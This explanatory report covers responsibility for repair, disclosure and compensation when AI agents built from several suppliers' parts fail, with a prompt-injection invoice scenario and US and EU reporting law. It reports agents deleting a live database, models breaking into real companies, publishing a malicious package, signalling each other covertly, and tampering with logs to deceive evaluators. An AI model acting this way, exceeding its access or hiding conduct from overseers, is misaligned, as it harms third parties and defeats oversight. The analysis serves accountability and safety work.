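# Who must fix, disclose and pay when an AI agent built from several suppliers' software fails

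## What is an agent made of, and what duties follow when it fails?

An AI agent is software in which a language model decides what steps to take toward a goal and other programs carry them out. Businesses use agents to write code, file expenses and pay bills. A company typically rents a model from one supplier, runs it inside a program from another, adds small extensions that strangers wrote, and connects the result to its own accounts and data. If the agent then deletes the wrong files or pays the wrong person, someone has to fix the flaw, tell the people affected and bear the loss. These duties often fall on different parties, and the law has only begun to settle who is responsible for each when an agent fails.

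### The parts of an agent

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) lists four components of an agent: a model, a harness, tools, and the environment in which the agent runs. The model is the trained network that takes in and produces text. The model provider is the company that trains the model and offers it, usually as a hosted service over the internet. The harness is the program that runs the model in a loop, gives it tools and carries out the actions it requests.

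Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses "harness" to mean the instructions and guardrails that a model operates under. Liu (2026), in the United Nations University report *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, uses it more broadly to mean the whole layer of software between the model's output and the outside world. The wider sense is more useful for assigning responsibility because an identifiable party writes and ships that software.

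A plugin is an add-on that gives the agent a new tool or new instructions. The deployer is the person or organisation that puts the agent to work and grants it access to accounts and data. The agent stack consists of the model, harness, plugins, supporting services and the deployer's settings. For any component, the supplier is upstream and anyone who builds on it or uses it is downstream.

Test results suggest that an agent's performance depends on its harness, the software around the model, as well as on the model itself. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites a comparison in which the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 2% on a set of 50 coding tasks in one harness and 12% in another. That is one task against six, so the exact ratio means little. Liu cites an older and much larger effect, in which wrapping GPT-3.5 in an iterative loop raised its accuracy on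 a coding test from 48.1% to 95.1%. If the harness changes how often an agent succeeds by that much, it very likely changes how the agent fails as well.

### One action, from request to effect

Suppose an employee of an accounting firm tells the firm's agent to pay a client's outstanding invoices.

1. Most of the important choices come before the request. The firm, as deployer, has picked a model and a harness and has handed over credentials such as a bank login. The plugins may come from a registry, a public catalogue of software packages. A plugin's author decides what goes into each version, and the registry's operator decides which versions people can download.
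2. The employee types the request. The harness assembles the text that the model will receive, which includes standing instructions, the request itself and a description of every available tool. The harness maker wrote the defaults, and the firm may have changed them.
3. The harness sends this text to the model provider's servers. The model responds with a structured request, for instance to open a certain file with the invoice-reading plugin. The provider controls this step through training and through any filters it runs. Its control stops there: according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, "the model never runs anything on its own."
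4. The harness runs the plugin. The plugin's author has determined how the code opens the document, which text it extracts and how it labels that text.
5. The harness returns the plugin's output to the model, and now the label matters. OpenAI trains its models to rank instructions by source, with system messages first, then the developer's, then the user's, and tool output last. Words from an invoice belong at the bottom of that order. If a plugin or harness presents them as though the user or the developer had written them, the model has less reason to ignore a command that an outsider planted there (an attack called prompt injection, which no single party can fully repair).
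6. The model responds with another structured request: send this amount to this account. The harness can execute it, refuse it, or stop and ask a human. Liu treats this decision as a layer of its own, with permission rules and approval gates, and separates the model's approval of an action from the system's. The harness maker builds the gate. The deployer usually decides how strict to make it.
7. The harness submits the payment with the firm's credentials. The bank receives a valid instruction from a customer, and the money moves. The harness reports the result to the model, and the loop continues until the model produces a final answer.

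One company can hold several of these positions. Anthropic sells models and also makes Claude Code, a harness. It runs the code for some tools, such as web search and code execution, on its own servers, so the model provider controls steps that the harness would otherwise control. One position can also be split among several parties. *LAAF* (2026), a proposed accountability framework, makes the model provider answerable for training and release, the application developer for prompts, tools and guardrails, and the deploying organisation for policies and the authority to override. That division fits a product from one software company, but in an open-source stack the "application developer" may be a harness maker plus a dozen plugin authors who don't know one another.

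### Repair, disclosure and compensation

Repair means removing a flaw and getting the corrected version to everyone who runs the software. Disclosure means telling the supplier who can fix the flaw, the people it harmed and, in some cases, an authority. Compensation means paying for the victim's loss. A party can repair only code it can change, and can disclose only what it knows. Compensation depends on whom the law holds liable and, in practice, on whether that party can pay.

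A breach in March 2026 split the duties among suppliers. LiteLLM is an open-source package that connects software to models from many providers, which makes it a supporting service in an agent stack. On March 24, attackers published two poisoned versions of it on PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, wrote in *Security Townhall Updates* that the trouble had apparently started further upstream. LiteLLM's build system ran a security scanner called Trivy without specifying a version. A compromised copy ran and gave the attackers the credentials LiteLLM used to publish releases.

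PyPI quarantined the poisoned versions after about 40 minutes, and LiteLLM's team worked with PyPI to delete them within hours. The team then replaced its keys and paused new releases, and it published a clean version on March 30, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026).

Mercor, a startup that provides training data to AI companies, used LiteLLM. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reported that Mercor had confirmed a breach by April 2. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter dated June 25, told the experts who work for it that an intruder had reached some of its systems between March 24 and 30 and had downloaded their personal data. The registry removed the poisoned package in under an hour, but the window of intrusion at Mercor ran for six days, because an upstream repair does not remove an intruder who is already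 inside a downstream company. The letter also described LiteLLM as a "code scanning tool", which is a description of Trivy. Mercor had the duty to inform the victims, and three months after the breach it gave them a wrong description of the component that had let the intruder in.

SC Media's *Mercor subjected to several breach-related lawsuits* reports at least four proposed class actions against Mercor, on grounds including negligence and breach of an implied contract. One of the earliest, filed on April 1, names only Mercor as a defendant, not LiteLLM or the company behind it, according to ComplianceHub, a compliance website. A registry made the first repair and LiteLLM gave the first warning, but that plaintiff sought payment from Mercor, which had written none of the poisoned code. The lawsuits don't establish that Mercor owes anything, and it may have good defences.

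### Vulnerability and incident

The duties don't all begin at the same moment. A vulnerability is a flaw that can make software do what it should not, whether or not any harm has occurred. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, includes weaknesses that someone could exploit on purpose or trigger by accident. Accidents matter a good deal with agents. An incident, for agents, is an event in which the agent caused harm or acted outside its authority. General computer-security usage is somewhat broader, and one of the definitions that NIST collects also covers events that put a system in imminent jeopardy. Some writers say "hazard" instead of "vulnerability". *FLARE-AI* (2026), a proposal for reporting flaws in AI systems, defines the two terms identically and attributes the difference to profession, with safety engineers using "hazard" and security specialists using "vulnerability".

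An incident in April 2026 at PocketOS, a platform for rental businesses, is an example of both. PocketOS was using the coding harness Cursor with the model Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task, the agent found an access token on the user's machine and used it to delete PocketOS's live database at Railway, its hosting company. According to Railway's account, given by Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, customers who deleted a database through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to change their minds, but the same command sent by a program through Railway's API took effect immediately.

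That missing delay was a vulnerability that existed before any agent was involved. The deletion was an incident, and the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) classes it as one because it caused actual harm, including a 30-hour outage for PocketOS and disruption for its customers. Railway later addressed the incident by recovering the data, and addressed the vulnerability for all its other customers by adding the 48-hour delay to the software interface.

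A vulnerability that nobody has triggered should be reported privately to whoever can fix it, and then fixed. There are no victims to notify or compensate yet. An incident has victims, but sometimes there is no obvious flaw to patch, because the agent misread its task and had enough access to cause harm.

### Cause, blame and liability

TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reported that PocketOS's founder blamed the surrounding systems more than the model, pointing to an interface that could erase a database and its backups in one call and to tokens with very broad permissions. Abdelwahab conceded part of this, writing that the token carried the widest access Railway offers and that Railway's process for creating tokens had not made it obvious which level of access to pick. But he also wrote that the agent had decided on the deletion without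 anyone telling it to. These claims are compatible, because people who argue over who is "responsible" for an agent are often answering different questions.

Causal responsibility concerns what produced the harm. For each of 1,901 AI incidents, *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) identifies the deployer, the provider and the upstream supplier of the "implicated component", meaning the part that failed or that the harm acted through. Railway's interface didn't fail, since it accepted a valid token and did what it had always done, but the harm still acted through it. A component can therefore be part of the cause even when it meets its maker's own standards.

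Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, traces causes through a stack using Promise Theory, a formal account of how independent parts cooperate. Each part can make commitments only about its own behaviour, and each recipient can reject what it receives, so causal responsibility tends to lie downstream. Even if the model's reply is bad, the software around the model (the harness) accepts it and acts on it, and the agent's owner has chosen to run the system. This reasoning fits step 6 above fairly well, because the harness can reject the reply there. It is weaker where the recipient cannot detect what is wrong with what it accepts. Burgess does not expect a single culprit in most cases, and allows that proof of negligent policies could shift the blame.

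Moral responsibility, or blame, depends on what a party knew and could have done. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, find that it spreads along the supply chain because no party knows everything relevant. Developers know their model's weaknesses but not how customers will use it, while the organisation that uses an agent knows the use but not the weaknesses. Suppliers may keep known risks confidential or not realise they have created one. Some risks also arise only when separately made parts interact, so no supplier could have found them by testing its own part. This is a serious problem for any rule that places all responsibility on parties further down the chain.

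Legal responsibility is what a court or regulator will enforce, and it does not always match blame. Reed and colleagues note that people who act through a human agent or a machine are not liable for every failure; their liability depends on what they could foresee and what precautions they took. Product liability can be stricter. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) summarises American law as allowing someone harmed by a defective product to claim against any link in the supply chain, usually regardless of how careful the maker was. So a supplier may have to pay without being at fault. It may also escape liability for carelessness if the law treats its software as a service and the victim cannot prove the carelessness.

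*Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of agents that carried out harmful requests, lists four candidates for fault in one of its cases: the agent itself, the owner who set no access controls, the framework developers who gave the agent unrestricted access to a computer's command line, and the provider whose training left the model susceptible. It does not choose among them.

### The accounting firm's invoice

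Return to the accounting firm, and suppose the following.

The firm's agent uses a hosted model rented from a model provider and an open-source harness. The harness came with a plugin that reads invoices, and a new maintainer has since taken over the plugin from its original author. The firm has given the agent full access to its banking.

The firm holds money and stores personal files for one of its clients, a private individual. An invoice arrives with a hidden instruction, and the agent opens the invoice in the course of its work.

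The plugin extracts the hidden text and passes it to the model as trusted. The model follows the instructions in it. The harness makes the payment without confirmation from anyone at the firm. The agent sends $100,000 of the client's money to a fraudster and deletes the client's personal files.

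## How do investigators establish which part failed?

The accounting firm's bank statement would show a $100,000 payment but not why the agent made it. The plugin may have mislabelled the invoice text, the model may have followed an instruction it should have ignored, or someone at the firm may have switched off a confirmation step. More than one of these can be true. To find out which, an investigator needs records held by several companies and a way to test whether a suspected part affected the outcome.

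### Possible causes and the records that test them

Aviation investigators look for causes beyond the pilot's mistake. The industry classifies accident causes at four levels, from the unsafe act itself up to how the organisation is managed. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) adapted this approach to AI agents, sorting possible causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors.

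System factors come from how developers built the agent, and they stay the same wherever it runs. They include the training data, the learning method, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding (roughly, the harness code). Contextual factors come from the particular job, such as an ambiguous request, a tool with more access than the task needs, or a web page with a planted instruction. A cognitive error occurs when the agent overlooks something, misunderstands it, chooses badly or carries out its choice wrongly.

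Cognitive errors are the causes closest to the harm, but Ezell and colleagues treat them as products of the system and the context. Investigators who find that the model misread an invoice therefore still need to establish why. The cause may be the model's training, which points to the model provider, or a plugin that presented a stranger's text as trusted, which points to the plugin's maintainer. The framework's categories overlap slightly, and investigators can file one cause under two of them if that helps to find something to fix.

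Under the framework, investigators would need activity logs, system documentation, access to the system, and information about the tools to test these explanations. In the invoice case, those records would be scattered roughly as follows.

| Suspected cause | Record that would test it | Who probably holds it |
|---|---|---|
| The invoice carried a hidden instruction | The original file | The firm, unless the agent deleted it |
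| The plugin presented the text as trusted | The plugin's code in the version that ran, and its raw output | The registry or maintainer for the code, the firm's harness log for the output |
| The harness asked nobody for approval | Default settings, and the settings in force that day | The harness maker and the firm |
| The agent had too much access | The permissions attached to the bank login | The firm and its bank |
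| The model misjudged where the instruction came from | The full text sent to the model, its reasoning and its reply | The firm's harness log, and the provider for any reasoning it hides from customers |
| Training left the model prone to obey such text | Training data, test results and the same version of the model | The model provider |

The last row is the hardest to investigate, because outsiders lack the records and the provider may not understand them. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues recount that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which suspected that several training changes had each looked beneficial but had together caused the problem.

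Public incident databases rely on published information, so they usually lack an agent's chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before it acts) and its browsing history. This limits even a large study such as *Whose Risks Count?*, which used language models to classify incidents from database entries and linked news articles. The models had to enter "unknown" where those sources did not identify the failed component or its supplier.

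The study doesn't report how often the failed component came from another supplier, so that is still an open question. The closest figure comes from a robustness check, in which counting component suppliers added 53 incidents to the original 1,901, mostly through Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and NVIDIA. That number can't serve as a rate because it covers only suppliers that file with the US securities regulator and leaves out every incident that had already qualified through its provider or deployer. The companies involved add little to the public record, since they reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents in their own securities filings.

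### Changing one part and running the agent again

Once investigators have the records, they can run a counterfactual test. They restore the conditions of the incident, change one part, run the agent again and compare the results. A model can respond differently to the same text each time, so a single rerun proves little. Suppose the agent pays the fraudster in 60 of 100 reruns with the original plugin and in 2 of 100 with a plugin that labels the text correctly. Replacing the plugin reduced the rate of payment by 58 percentage points under those conditions and with that model.

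Now suppose the investigator restores the faulty plugin and makes the harness ask for approval. An employee sees an unfamiliar account number and refuses the payment, and the harm rate again drops to almost nothing. Letting the firm's bank login pay only known suppliers has the same effect, and using a different model might too. The payment went through only because all four parts allowed it, so a change to any of them would have stopped it. The test therefore identifies several causes, and their contributions add up to more than 100% because each of the four can account for nearly all of the 60 points. How much of the loss each supplier should bear is a legal question that rerunning the test can't settle.

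The test can also miss causes. If two plugins had each read the invoice and passed its text along as trusted, correcting only one would not change the outcome. An investigator who changed one part at a time would wrongly clear both.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can read failure logs and find the agent and the step that caused the failure. Its benchmark, Who&When, contains failure logs from 127 systems in which several agents work together. Human annotators marked the responsible agent and the decisive error, defined as the earliest step where a correct action would have turned the failure into a success. The best method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time.

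Those scores come from early-2025 models and are weak evidence of what current models could do. A more lasting limitation is that the benchmark's definition always selects the earliest decisive step, so it produces one culprit even when a later approval gate would also have prevented the failure. It also identifies an agent rather than a component, and two agents in a team may run on the same model and harness.

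### Anthropic's first account

In the summer of 2026 Anthropic had to investigate its own models in this way. Before releasing a model, the company measures its hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model receives a fictional scenario and must break into a machine to find hidden information. Irregular, a company that tests frontier models, had built some of the environments for these exercises. Anthropic told the models in its prompt that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the environment was connected to the internet.

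Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company found the incidents. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Anthropic started checking its transcripts on July 23, stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day, and had identified three incidents by July 24. It told Irregular and began contacting the three affected organisations on July 27. The two it managed to reach had not noticed anything. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 runs by the time it published its account on July 30.

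- Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company and found a real one with nearly the same name. In four separate runs it attacked that company's systems. It reached a database with several hundred rows of live data, and in one run it deleted a user's account.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, and 15 real systems installed it within the hour before PyPI removed it. One of them was a scanner belonging to a security company. The model obtained that company's credentials and used them to get into its database.
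- An internal research model lost contact with its assigned target, searched for alternatives and broke into an unrelated company's systems. It eventually wrote that the company was real, and it stopped.

The July account described these events as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where "harness" includes the test set-up around the model. Anthropic argued that the models had been given false information and had, arguably reasonably, mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. It saw no sign that any model had pursued a goal of its own. It was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped without prompting.

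There was evidence against this reading from the start. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution", but then reasoned its way back to the view that everything was simulated. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on.

### What the reruns showed

In September Anthropic withdrew much of that reading. It conceded that its claims about what the models believed were too strong, because its evidence was what the models had said they believed. It now found two faults in the models themselves. Their reasoning was biased, in that they interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and they were reckless, in that they were willing to do harm to finish the task.

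It also disclosed a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outside party's system in January 2026. The July search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An automated scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

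To test what caused the behaviour, the researchers cut off a transcript shortly before a harmful act, edited what the model could see and let it continue many times. In the longer continuations, another Claude model simulated the outside systems' responses. A language model then judged whether the harmful act had happened again.

Investigators did not need a rerun to assess the role of the network connection. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have occurred if the environment had been sealed as intended. But a separate case suggests that the misconduct doesn't require an accidental connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* notes that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access.

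None of the prompts said which systems the model was allowed to attack. When the researchers inserted a reminder of the permitted scope directly before the model's next action, Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns, compared with 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. Opus 4.7 took some action against the real company in about 69% of unedited reruns, but in none when a note from the operator prohibited access. Anthropic wrote the prompts, so these results implicate it as the test's author as well as the model's maker.

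The research model looked for other targets after the environment automatically shut down the machine it was attacking. When it had a command for ending a broken task without penalty, it always quit within four turns of losing its target. The early Opus 4.6 tried to quit eight times. Anthropic attributes the failure of the first attempt to a misconfiguration in its own evaluation harness.

The reruns weakened the July account most in its explanation of the model's behavior. If Mythos 5 had attacked real systems only because it took them for simulations, evidence that they were real should have stopped it. When the model was given such evidence just before committing to publish the package, the share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed near 45%. It abandoned its original route only when a line in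 the output stated outright that the host was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of reruns.

In reruns from the same point in the transcript, the research model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. Its original decision to stop, which the July account treated as encouraging, may have been luck.

In another comparison, Anthropic changed the model and kept the situation the same. It gave eight models a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82%, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic cautions that these rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give, because an automated auditor was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour. It adds that nobody knows how often such conditions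 arise in ordinary use, and that the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

These figures are better evidence that Mythos 5 was unusual than that newer models are safer. Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company in four runs, scored 22% on the same exercise, lower than both newer models.

Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. It released the version without those exercises, which its employees found more usable and which had scored only slightly worse on its alignment tests. It now calls removing the exercises a mistake. In a later experiment, researchers took a checkpoint from midway through the training of Mythos 5 and continued training it with a broader set of such exercises. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher means more biased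 reasoning, the resulting model averaged about 2.8 and the released one about 4.1. The experiment tested how a different training decision would have changed the model, and only Anthropic could run it because it owned the checkpoint. Anthropic still found no single root cause for the bias.

### When the investigator is also a suspect

Anthropic trained these models, wrote their instructions, ran part of the test harness and held the transcripts. Its July account leaned towards the explanation least damaging to its models' reputation. This may not have been deliberate, as the company had spent a week investigating and wanted to disclose quickly. But it accepted the models' written reasoning as a guide to what had happened, and that reasoning favoured the models.

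The September findings deserve more trust, partly because Anthropic disclosed, against its own interest, that it had released the worse-behaved of two versions. The claims that serve its interest have weaker support. Anthropic says that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, but also that it doesn't know how often the triggering conditions occur there.

Irregular was in a similar position. In its July account, Anthropic blamed the open connection on a "misunderstanding" between the two companies. It did not say which of them should have checked the connection, but noted that Irregular was conducting its own investigation, which produced a post-mortem in August. Johnson (2026) reported in *Irregular says 'human oversight' responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* that Irregular, which built the environment, attributed the escapes to human oversight and argued that a full test of a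 model's hacking ability requires internet access. Anthropic, which built the models, later found faults in them too. These accounts are compatible because the test for causes can implicate both human mistakes and model faults. Anthropic said it would approach the repairs as though it alone were responsible, which is a sensible way to get things fixed but does not settle who was to blame.

Using Claude to investigate Claude is a subtler problem. Anthropic tested whether an existing monitor based on Claude Opus 4.8 would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. The Claude review of 9.2 million transcripts may share this weakness, which would make the finding of "nothing else as serious" less reliable than the size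 of the search suggests.

Outside investigators can help if they get enough access. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript so others can check its analysis. It has also signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents. METR may read transcripts outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks at first and can be extended if both sides agree.

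METR investigated the OpenAI and Hugging Face intrusion unpaid, with six days on site, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. METR found that 7% of the transcripts it examined were spoofed. Investigators therefore need to check an agent's transcript against other evidence, such as network logs or the records of the company whose systems the agent entered.

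At the accounting firm, too, every party that holds evidence has a stake in the result. As long as the provider still offers the same version of the model, the firm can rerun the invoice with the approval step switched on, or with a plugin that labels the text correctly. This gives the firm a way to check if the provider blames the plugin. But the firm cannot rerun the model's training, so if the plugin's maintainer blames the training, only the provider can check.

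## Who must tell the people harmed, the authorities and the public?

Most duties to disclose an incident begin when a company learns of it. The accounting firm will soon notice a missing $100,000, but its harness maker and model provider may never learn of it. In July 2026, Hugging Face detected an intrusion into its systems and told the public before either it or OpenAI knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. OpenAI had seen warning signs for weeks but hadn't understood them.

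### The notices in the OpenAI and Hugging Face case

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can break into software, with its usual safeguards switched off. The agents were not supposed to have open internet access, but they could install software through Artifactory, JFrog's package service, which OpenAI hosted itself. Agents exploited flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet, where they looked for the answers to the test. OpenAI's technical report, published on August 26, gives most of the dates.

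- Late May: An internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using Artifactory as a message board to communicate with other agents. The team also saw agents reach the internet when they had no permission to.
- June 27: A monitoring tool raised an alert about activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.
- July 5 to 7: After an outage, responders found that Artifactory had an unauthorised user and signs of a compromise at administrator level. OpenAI took that copy offline, told JFrog about the flaw on July 6 and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7.
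- July 11 to 13: Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems.
- July 16: Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.
- July 17: OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data.
- July 20: After a new alert the day before, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved and told Hugging Face.
- July 21: OpenAI told the public.

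In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system and said it did not know which model the system had used. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement, and it advised users to replace their access tokens and promised to contact affected parties directly. The notice was useful even though it did not identify a culprit, because users can replace a token without knowing who might have stolen it.

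The two companies needed each other's records to identify the source. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in an account on another company's service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, and it reported that its own investigation had found the same storage account and the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

OpenAI acted quickly once it made the connection, but by then about eight weeks had passed since its staff first saw agents on the internet without permission. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains part of the delay. The leaders who handled the July 5 response either did not know about the message board that another team had seen in May or did not understand its significance. They reported a vulnerability in JFrog's product within a day, but did not recognise that their own agents were the larger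 problem.

An earlier warning might have helped Hugging Face. On May 26, in a separate research run, OpenAI's agents found six Hugging Face user tokens exposed online and used them to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity was connected to the July break-in, but the break-in also relied on 14 exposed user credentials. A report in May would have given Hugging Face six weeks to look for other exposed credentials.

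### The other third parties

On July 21, OpenAI (2026) named one company that its models had broken into, Hugging Face. A week later it added that the models had used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more during other evaluations. They had used one of the four to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read from the remaining two. OpenAI did not name the services but promised to notify their owners.

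The public first learned one of the names from Reuters, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). The cloud company Modal Labs said that OpenAI's agent had accessed its systems. Hugging Face then clarified that nobody had compromised Modal itself. One of Modal's customers had left a program open to the internet, and the agent had used it as a base for its attack.

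OpenAI could therefore tell Modal, but might not be able to tell the customer directly, because perhaps only Modal knew whose program it was. This problem is common with agents that move across the internet. A promise to notify "service owners" covers notice to a company like Modal, but not that company's notice to its customer.

OpenAI's technical report later confirmed Modal's role but still called the storage service "Organization 1". It also described warning signs from May and June that the July 21 announcement had left out. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI that same week and other states' attorneys general had asked the company to preserve documents.

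### Was OpenAI legally required to report?

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require developers of frontier models, meaning those that use the most computing power, to report a "critical safety incident". *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) finds that the three laws define the term identically and that the Hugging Face intrusion arguably falls outside that definition.

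Under California's law, in force since January 1, 2026, a developer has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. If someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. New York's law sets a 72-hour limit but does not take effect until January 1, 2027, so it could not have applied in July. Arnold and Llerena, writing that month, counted Illinois's law among the existing state laws.

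Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Nobody has reported any such harm here.

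The remaining category requires no harm, but it sets three conditions that must all hold.

The model must have used "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought it uncertain whether this had happened. The agents had bypassed restrictions, but they might simply have tried every available route, and no public account showed them hiding anything. OpenAI's technical report has since stated that the models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs or message logs so that the evaluator would not realise they had cheated, and that their written reasoning explicitly described this aim. A regulator would still have to show that such attempts were part of the July events and were aimed at OpenAI's monitoring, which is slightly different from fooling a grader.

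The deception must also have occurred outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. ExploitGym was an evaluation, but its designers built it to measure hacking of an assigned target, not to make models deceive OpenAI or attack a real company. Arnold and Llerena consider this condition arguably met, and it is probably the easiest of the three to satisfy.

Finally, the incident must have happened "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena regard this as the hardest condition. The incident caused limited financial damage and hurt nobody, so it fell far short of 50 deaths. Almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the risk a little, and the drafters presumably meant a larger increase than that. But California's statute lists a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight as one of the ways a catastrophic risk can arise. OpenAI has also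 called the incident a "warning shot" for the world, which would make it harder for its lawyers to argue that the incident showed no increase in risk.

The case for a duty to report is therefore stronger than it looked in July, but a company could still defend not filing. Arnold and Llerena object that the law requires a report only if somebody already knows the model was deceptive or dangerous, when a regulator needs the report to find that out.

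The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had a broader test. It covered a model acting autonomously without a user's request, and the critical failure of technical controls, if either gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. It did not require deception. The Hugging Face intrusion would have fitted that wording much better, but New York adopted California's definition before its own law took effect.

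Even a mandatory report would have gone to a state agency and contained little more than a date and a short summary. None of these provisions requires a developer to notify a company attacked by the developer's model, and none applies to a harness maker, plugin author or deployer that has not trained a frontier model itself.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a federal bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on July 23, would have made little difference, though they cited the intrusion as an example. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the bill requires reports only for events outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and that this incident began in a test.

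### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has separate reporting rules for models and for the systems that companies build with them.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to document serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations falls into this category. The duty has applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2, 2026.

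A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The code of practice that accompanies the Act adds reporting deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code.

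The Hugging Face intrusion is more likely to qualify under Article 55 than under the state laws, because Article 55 doesn't require deception and has no threshold of 50 deaths. But an internal prototype carried out most of the intrusion, and it is debatable whether the article covers a model its developer has never put on the European market. GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part, was released in July.

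Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether people qualify for credit. Providers generally have 15 days to report a serious incident to the authority in the country where it occurred. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Under Article 26, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the authorities.

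The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. Article 73 will have little practical effect before those dates.

The "provider" of an agent assembled from several suppliers' parts is whoever puts the finished product on the market under its own name. A company that builds a high-risk agent for its own use can be both provider and deployer, while a plugin author is usually neither. The Act requires component suppliers to give a high-risk system's provider the information it needs, but it exempts most free and open-source components, and many plugins are free and open-source.

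### When the agent exposes or destroys personal data

The duty to tell victims directly comes mainly from data-protection law. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a controller is the party that decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. A breach includes the accidental or unlawful loss or destruction of personal data as well as its unauthorized disclosure, so an agent that deletes personal data can cause a breach even if no outsider sees it.

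A controller must notify the data-protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. If the risk is high, the controller must also tell the affected people without undue delay. A processor must tell the controller without undue delay and does not normally contact the affected people itself.

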